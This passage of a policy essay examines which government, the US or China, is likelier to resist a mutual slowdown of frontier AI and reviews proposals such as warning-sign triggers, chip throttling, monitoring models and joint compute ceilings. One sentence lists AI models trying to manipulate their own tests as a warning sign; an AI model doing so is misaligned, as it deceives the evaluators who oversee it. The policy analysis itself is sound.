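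If American officials instead came to expect China to overtake them, they would have more reason to propose a freeze, and China would have more reason to refuse it. Agreement is hardest when both sides are optimistic. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued similarly in *The Causes of War* (1973) that countries tend to fight when each is confident of doing well. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading "by a lot" and would stay ahead, while Qi's experts described China as closing the gap. If the two governments hold these views, neither has much reason to accept a limit that freezes their present positions.

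### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. The developer cannot recall the model later, and users can remove many of its safeguards. A limit on frontier AI might therefore ban releasing open-weight models above some level of capability.

China would probably be the laggard on such a ban. The best open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed. Free models help Chinese companies win users abroad who might otherwise choose American products. Official statements also support this strategy. Guo first responded to the calls for a slowdown by asking all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI, and the 2025 action plan supports open-source communities.

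The United States would not necessarily favor a ban on open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to release such models, partly so that American models become a global standard. A ban would still hurt American companies less than Chinese ones, because American companies earn most of their revenue from closed models.

Chinese interests could also change. Alibaba, which had released many open models, kept its large Qwen3-Max model closed in 2025. If more Chinese companies came to depend on selling access to closed models, they would lose less from a ban on open releases.

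### Military use

The United States was among the main opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva, while China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons.

But China defines such weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it described the "unacceptable" weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their use, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so a ban limited to weapons with all five features would require almost no restraint from China or anyone else.

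On nuclear weapons, by contrast, China was the laggard. The United States stated in its 2022 nuclear policy review that a human would remain involved in every decision to use them, and American officials urged China and Russia to say the same. China did not do so jointly with the United States until November 2024. Neither country was among the 35 that endorsed principles on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

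Washington is therefore more likely to be the laggard on a binding treaty, but this is little evidence of how far each country would restrict its own forces. A proposal that covered ordinary drones as well as weapons that nobody can stop would be a much better test of China's position.

### Inspection

Inspectors checking a limit on frontier AI might want to count chips, examine records of training runs or test unreleased models. China has long resisted similar scrutiny of its nuclear forces. It argues that openness favors the stronger side, because a small arsenal depends more on secrecy to survive. It declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia in 2020, and in July 2024 it suspended its arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan.

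Chip counts would create another problem for Beijing. If companies in China hold smuggled American chips, as Feith's testimony suggests, an accurate count would expose the smuggling. Beijing might fear that Washington would use the results to tighten export controls.

But American governments have resisted inspection too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspections could reveal commercial secrets. Both countries accept routine inspections of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but an American law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. The country leading in AI has more secrets to lose. Trump's comment about not opening up while leading applies even more clearly to inspection than to a shared limit on pace.

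China is still the likelier laggard here because it has a longer record of refusal, but that could change with the inspection method. If inspectors only counted chips from outside a data center, American companies would have little reason to object, but Chinese companies with smuggled chips would have more. If inspectors examined how a model works, American companies would probably object more.

The two governments have discussed milder forms of openness. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Each could share these practices without letting the other examine its models.

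### Whether any other country is pivotal

No other country currently has companies that match the leading American and Chinese ones, so none could single-handedly cancel the effect of a US–China limit in the near term. That could change if the limit lasted for years, because companies elsewhere would have time to catch up.

Suppliers matter more for limits on computing. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Their governments could help enforce a ceiling by tracking or restricting sales, or weaken it by refusing to do so, though American pressure has often persuaded them to cooperate on export controls.

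Countries that host foreign data centers could also become pivotal. If a ceiling applied only to computers in the United States and China, companies could build the rest of their capacity in the Gulf states or Southeast Asia. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the ceiling to American and Chinese companies wherever they operate, which would make the two governments less dependent on other countries' consent.

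The United States is already organizing some of these countries. In November 2026 it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine of them. China News Service reported that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that countries should not form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI. This group could later help enforce a limit, but for now it probably strengthens Beijing's suspicion that American partnerships in AI exist to hold China back.

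### Whether the statements are sincere

A government can sound willing to slow down because it expects the other to refuse. Suppose that Beijing did not want a slowdown but would gain international approval, worth 1, by proposing one. If Washington accepted, Beijing would have to slow down and would lose 10. Beijing would gain on average from the insincere offer as long as it thought the chance of acceptance was below 10 percent. Trump's repeated refusals lower that chance, so a Chinese offer made now would be weaker evidence that Beijing wanted a slowdown than one made to a president who might accept it.

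Western governments faced this problem with nuclear disarmament in 1955. For years they had proposed limits on armed forces that the Soviet Union rejected, but on May 10 it accepted many of their main points, including ceilings on troop numbers. *The Arms Race* (1958), by the British politician and disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, recounts that the United States did not take up the offer and that in September its representative placed a reservation on all of its earlier proposals. Embarrassment was not the only reason, since Washington also doubted that inspectors could find hidden nuclear weapons. Still, years of American statements had not predicted what the United States would accept.

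China's calls for global governance of AI raise a similar doubt. Beijing gives up little by making them while Washington rejects the idea, and they appeal to developing countries that want a larger voice at the UN. China also did not join the 2024 Seoul statement on severe risks, which was more specific than the general principles Beijing usually supports.

A government may also exaggerate its reluctance, because a reluctant party can demand better terms. The Trump administration sought a channel for reporting AI incidents in the same month that Trump refused to slow down. In November, Bessent said that as the technology advanced, the two countries would need to engage on "new areas of risk management." These steps show that American policy is somewhat less opposed to cooperation than Trump's remarks suggest, but not that the administration is secretly willing to slow down.

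Company leaders have similar incentives. An executive who expects competitors to refuse can safely call for an industry-wide slowdown, and may gain a reputation for responsibility. Amodei's proposal was more credible on one point, because Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees without waiting for other companies to do the same. But Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone, and its leaders would face the same pressure from competitors that the two governments face from each other.

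Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. China makes companies wait for approval before they launch certain AI services, which shows that it will delay releases for reasons it considers important, although much of the review concerns political content. The United States has given up chip sales to keep computing power from China, but that policy restrains Chinese AI developers, not American ones. Neither government has yet held back its leading developers for the sake of the other's safety or in return for the other's restraint.

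## Proposals for US–China restraint and how they treat the reluctant side

Several recent proposals for a US–China deal on frontier AI concentrate on persuading China. But the United States is currently more likely to be the side reluctant to slow development, so a proposal also has to give Washington a reason to agree. A majority vote cannot overrule either government, and there is no deal unless both join. The remaining options are terms that neither side opposes, pressure, payments, unequal limits, and steps that each government would take regardless of what the other did.

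### Agreeing on the dangers first

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed five modest steps in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September talks. The main idea was for the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, one that would require them to slow down. The phrase came from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. The definition could start narrow and widen later, so a reluctant government could accept it without yet agreeing to slow down.

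| Proposed step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A hotline for urgent AI safety concerns | The leaders agreed on a channel for incidents but did not define an incident |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None published |
| A working group on slowing development, with a date to meet | A general dialogue on AI, with an exchange due by November |
| A joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI | None published |
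| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | None published |

The summit produced versions of the two least demanding steps. Underdal's law would predict this, but nothing published shows that either government asked for the other three steps.

A narrow definition might never widen, because widening it would also need both governments' consent. The Center for American Progress acknowledges other doubts, including that Beijing might negotiate in bad faith and that nobody could enforce the result. It replies that the United States would lose little by talking and that some steps help even if the other side does nothing. For example, if American companies published their research on controlling AI, Chinese developers might use it in the open-weight models they release. Safer Chinese models would benefit the United States too, so Washington would not need to make publication conditional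 on China acting in return.

The same report gives some reason to think Washington's position could change. On September 8, Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause." Read literally, that leaves open a pause if China also pauses, although he may just have wanted a reason to refuse. The administration had also used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, so it will delay American companies when it sees a security reason, even without a Chinese promise.

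Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or unusual jumps in computing use. When these signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before a dangerous ability arrived. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, likewise considers a sweeping slowdown unlikely but thinks the two countries could cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

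The reluctant side may accept future limits more easily than immediate ones, because any sacrifice is distant and may never be required. But it would probably insist on a late trigger, such as AI doing 90 percent of the research at leading companies rather than 50 percent.

The laggard could also get a second veto if both governments had to confirm that a warning sign had appeared. To avoid that, they could let outside evaluators apply a numerical test that triggers the brake automatically. Each government would then consent only once, as Montreal Protocol members did when they accepted its rule on adjustments. Wagman accepts that no one can verify compliance perfectly, and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides prefer to comply.

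The two governments would still have to decide whether the brake stops one country or both. Washington would probably want it to stop both, which would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would want it to stop only the country where the sign appeared.

### A compact for the G20

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact." The compact would include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

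The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China could each block the compact. The members' latest agreement on AI is the best guide to what they would accept. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member, including China and Russia, backed an American framework that favors light regulation. The compact would therefore probably make the independent checks voluntary. It would probably also affirm human control, which the United States and China already endorse for military decisions.

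Britain could go ahead with fewer countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable as obstacles. A smaller coalition could adopt stricter rules, but without the two leading powers it would have the same weakness as the nuclear ban.

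Britain's plans show how a reluctant country can hold up others. The government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ministers may reasonably want common rules so that companies do not have to follow a different set in each country. But if Washington or Beijing is slow to agree, Britain will wait longer for a law it could pass by itself.

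### Threatening to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual slowdown. It could throttle China's supply of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, or restrict trade more widely.

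Such a threat worsens China's alternative to a deal. If Beijing valued an unrestricted race at 5 and a matched slowdown at 4, it would refuse the slowdown, but it would accept if throttling reduced the value of the race to 3. Both governments must still consent, and if Goldstein and Salib are right about second place, the terms would have to let China catch up eventually.

By Underdal's measure, American leverage depends on how much China wants the chips and how far the United States controls the supply. American control is considerable, although it relies on Dutch and Taiwanese companies. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China, and that the rules of January 2026 could still allow the sale of up to 2 million Nvidia H200 chips. Washington therefore still has many chips it could withhold.

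China's interest in the chips is less clear. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) says that China does not want the chips Washington has offered. The heads of Chinese laboratories have asked for more chips, but their government may prefer to build up domestic suppliers. If it does, cutting off sales would hurt the laboratories without necessarily changing Beijing's policy.

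China can also retaliate. It mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths and refines an even larger share, and manufacturers need them for magnets, motors and weapons. After Beijing tightened export controls on rare earths in 2025, Washington agreed to a truce that eased restrictions on both sides. The National Interest article argues that fear of disrupting trade was already shaping American policy on chips. A threat limited to chips would expose the United States to less retaliation than a general trade threat, but Beijing would still decide how to respond.

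A threat also works only if compliance ends it. Washington would have to promise to loosen its controls once China slowed down, and Beijing would have to believe the promise. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a US government that has not decided whether to trade its controls for concessions or enforce them strictly, and says a middle path is more likely. A middle path could leave Beijing with little to fear from refusing or to gain from agreeing.

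Throttling could make the United States more reluctant. For example, the United States might value a race at 5 and a matched slowdown at 5.5. If throttling weakened China enough to raise the value of the race to 6, the United States would no longer want the slowdown. The threat of throttling is therefore more useful for reaching a deal if China agrees before the United States carries it out.

Chinese officials may suspect that this is the real aim. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that when its writer mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

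*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States, rather than China, is the reluctant side. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the system will rapidly produce far more capable successors, and it threatens war unless American development slows. The resulting agreement mostly restrains the United States, and China may also get older American models or a share of the economic gains. Threatening war could persuade a reluctant United States, but it would be extremely dangerous. China could instead threaten to restrict rare earth exports, which would be less drastic but carry the same risk of retaliation.

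### Paying the country in second place

A formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to the claim that China will not accept second place. In the model, a leader and a follower both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do better still by advancing secretly while the other paused. They can pay for monitoring, which may expose a secret advance in time to respond.

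Let *C* be a country's payoff from a mutual pause, *R* its payoff from a race and *T* its payoff from a successful secret advance. Let *w* be the number of months in which the other country can still respond, and *k* the cost of monitoring. The pause needs a level of monitoring *m* that satisfies, for both countries,

ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *k*.

The left side is the least monitoring that deters a country from cheating, and the right side is the most it will accept. Both countries share *m*, so the one that gains less from the pause limits how much monitoring there can be. A version of Underdal's law therefore applies to inspection as well as to the limit.

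Gan's main example sets *C* at 2.5, *R* at 1, *T* at 3.2 and *k* at 27. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it can copy less as the gap closes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. One that starts at month 24 would need only 5.7 months. The pause becomes too expensive to monitor after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would move that point to month 31.8.

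Those figures assume that the two countries would have equal strategic control if they raced. Gan also tries unequal shares, which the pause preserves.

| Follower's share of control | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| 55% | 25.7 |
| 50% | 18.9 |
| 45% | 10.8 |
| 40% | 2.9 |

A follower with a smaller share gains less from the pause and more from a successful secret advance, so it will pay less for monitoring while needing more of it.

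Sharing benefits could break this link. Suppose the follower would have a 40 percent share in a race, but the agreement guaranteed it half. Under Gan's formula, the pause could then last until about month 17 instead of month 3. Before monitoring costs, the leader's payoff from the pause would fall from 2.86 to 2.5, still about twice the 1.24 it would get from racing. The payoffs are invented, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact months.

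Finding something for the two countries to share is difficult. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) earlier proposed that both back a single, world-leading laboratory. If both had full access to its work, neither would fall behind the other. But each would have to trust the other with its most valuable technology, and a joint laboratory would slow development only if the two governments also agreed on a pace.

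Access to American models is a weaker offer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents shared technology mainly as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI. China trails the United States by only months, so last year's American model might be no better than what Chinese companies already have. Beijing might value looser export controls more.

Paying China in chips, however, could undermine the agreement. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12. Deterring a secret advance then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. Money or access to computers in American data centers would be less risky, because the United States could cut off future payments or access if China cheated. China would therefore want a guarantee that the United States could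 not do so on a pretext.

### Equal and unequal limits on computing

Even people who favor a cap disagree about its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set thresholds. Their outright limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Each of the four applies the same thresholds to everyone, including the United States and China.

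*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the lowest limit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²². A council led by the United States and China would oversee the agreement, and inspectors would locate AI chips and monitor their use.

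This is almost certainly far below what either government would accept now. Scher and colleagues base their case on the risk of human extinction. If leaders in both countries became convinced of that risk, each country would want strict limits for its own sake and would need little compensation. The proposal therefore depends on changing what the reluctant side wants, and it offers little to a government that remains unconvinced.

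An equal cap on each training run could leave total computing power unequal. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival could carry out ten times as many permitted runs and serve more customers. Beijing could present the rule as equal treatment while Washington kept much of its advantage. If Beijing cared more about total capacity, it would probably ask for a cap on that too.

Separate national caps could then narrow the gap by fixed dates, as the Kigali schedules did for refrigerants. If American capacity stayed at 100, China's limit might rise from 10 to 20 after one year, 35 after three and 50 after five. China would not be locked into its present position, and the United States would know how much of its lead it was giving up and when.

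Such a schedule would need a chip count that both governments trusted. Washington might have to promise not to punish Chinese companies for smuggled chips that the count revealed. Gan's results also suggest that each increase should depend on better monitoring, because each side would have less time to respond to cheating as China's capacity approached America's. If the increases were automatic, the schedule could satisfy Beijing at first but become impossible to enforce later.

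### A ceiling that both countries raise together

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed recent proposal for a matched slowdown. It recommends a deal called Plan A but does not forecast that it will happen. Under the deal, as described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would take joint control of new chip supplies, trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and move them to data centers that both could inspect. They would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when they would pause near the level of the best human experts.

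Plan A assumes that China would agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. This could plausibly win over the follower, but the leader would lose its advantage in a tie. The scenario assumes away the reluctance of the United States, currently the party less willing to slow down, by making its president wise and farsighted from the start. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

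Once the deal is in force, the more cautious government can veto any increase in the ceiling. New techniques are harder to handle. In a 2031 episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. After the two presidents bargain and threaten each other, Xi accepts a ban "if the US does too."

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure, and that Beijing would tend to reject any procedure Washington liked. Kokotajlo replied that handling disputes case by case would still improve on the present situation, and invited better ideas. Setting a default for new techniques would be one improvement. If the treaty listed permitted techniques, new ones would stay banned until both governments approved them. If it listed only banned techniques, the more reluctant government could keep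 a new one legal by refusing to add it to the list.

To discourage either country from leaving the deal, Plan A lets each destroy much of the other's computing capacity, but a country that did so would lose its own. Kokotajlo also worries that if the deal broke down, the race would start with 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before the deal, and he wants the countries to destroy the data centers built in the meantime. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, answers that vulnerable data centers could tempt a government to strike first or to act on a false alarm. Economic penalties for leaving would be safer, but they would be less likely to deter a government that expected to win the race.

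### Minimums that each government keeps alone

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, his reason is that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. *America First* similarly asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since the case for coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake it.

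If this is right, American restraint would restrain China somewhat, even without Beijing's consent. In Gan's example, though, a follower that initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's work still catches up a year after the leader stops. Some American safety rules could even increase the risk to the world as a whole by slowing the leader at a late stage, when catching up would give the follower very capable systems.

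A unilateral minimum therefore suits measures that are worth taking even if the other side does nothing. Protecting models from theft, testing them before release and publishing safety research are better candidates than a long pause. Each government could declare such a minimum and promise to match only what the other added above it, much as in Molina and colleagues' climate scheme.

The minimum would need to be a law, or something else that a new president or a trade dispute could not easily undo. Each government would also have to set the minimum before bargaining began, so that it could not pass off existing plans as concessions.
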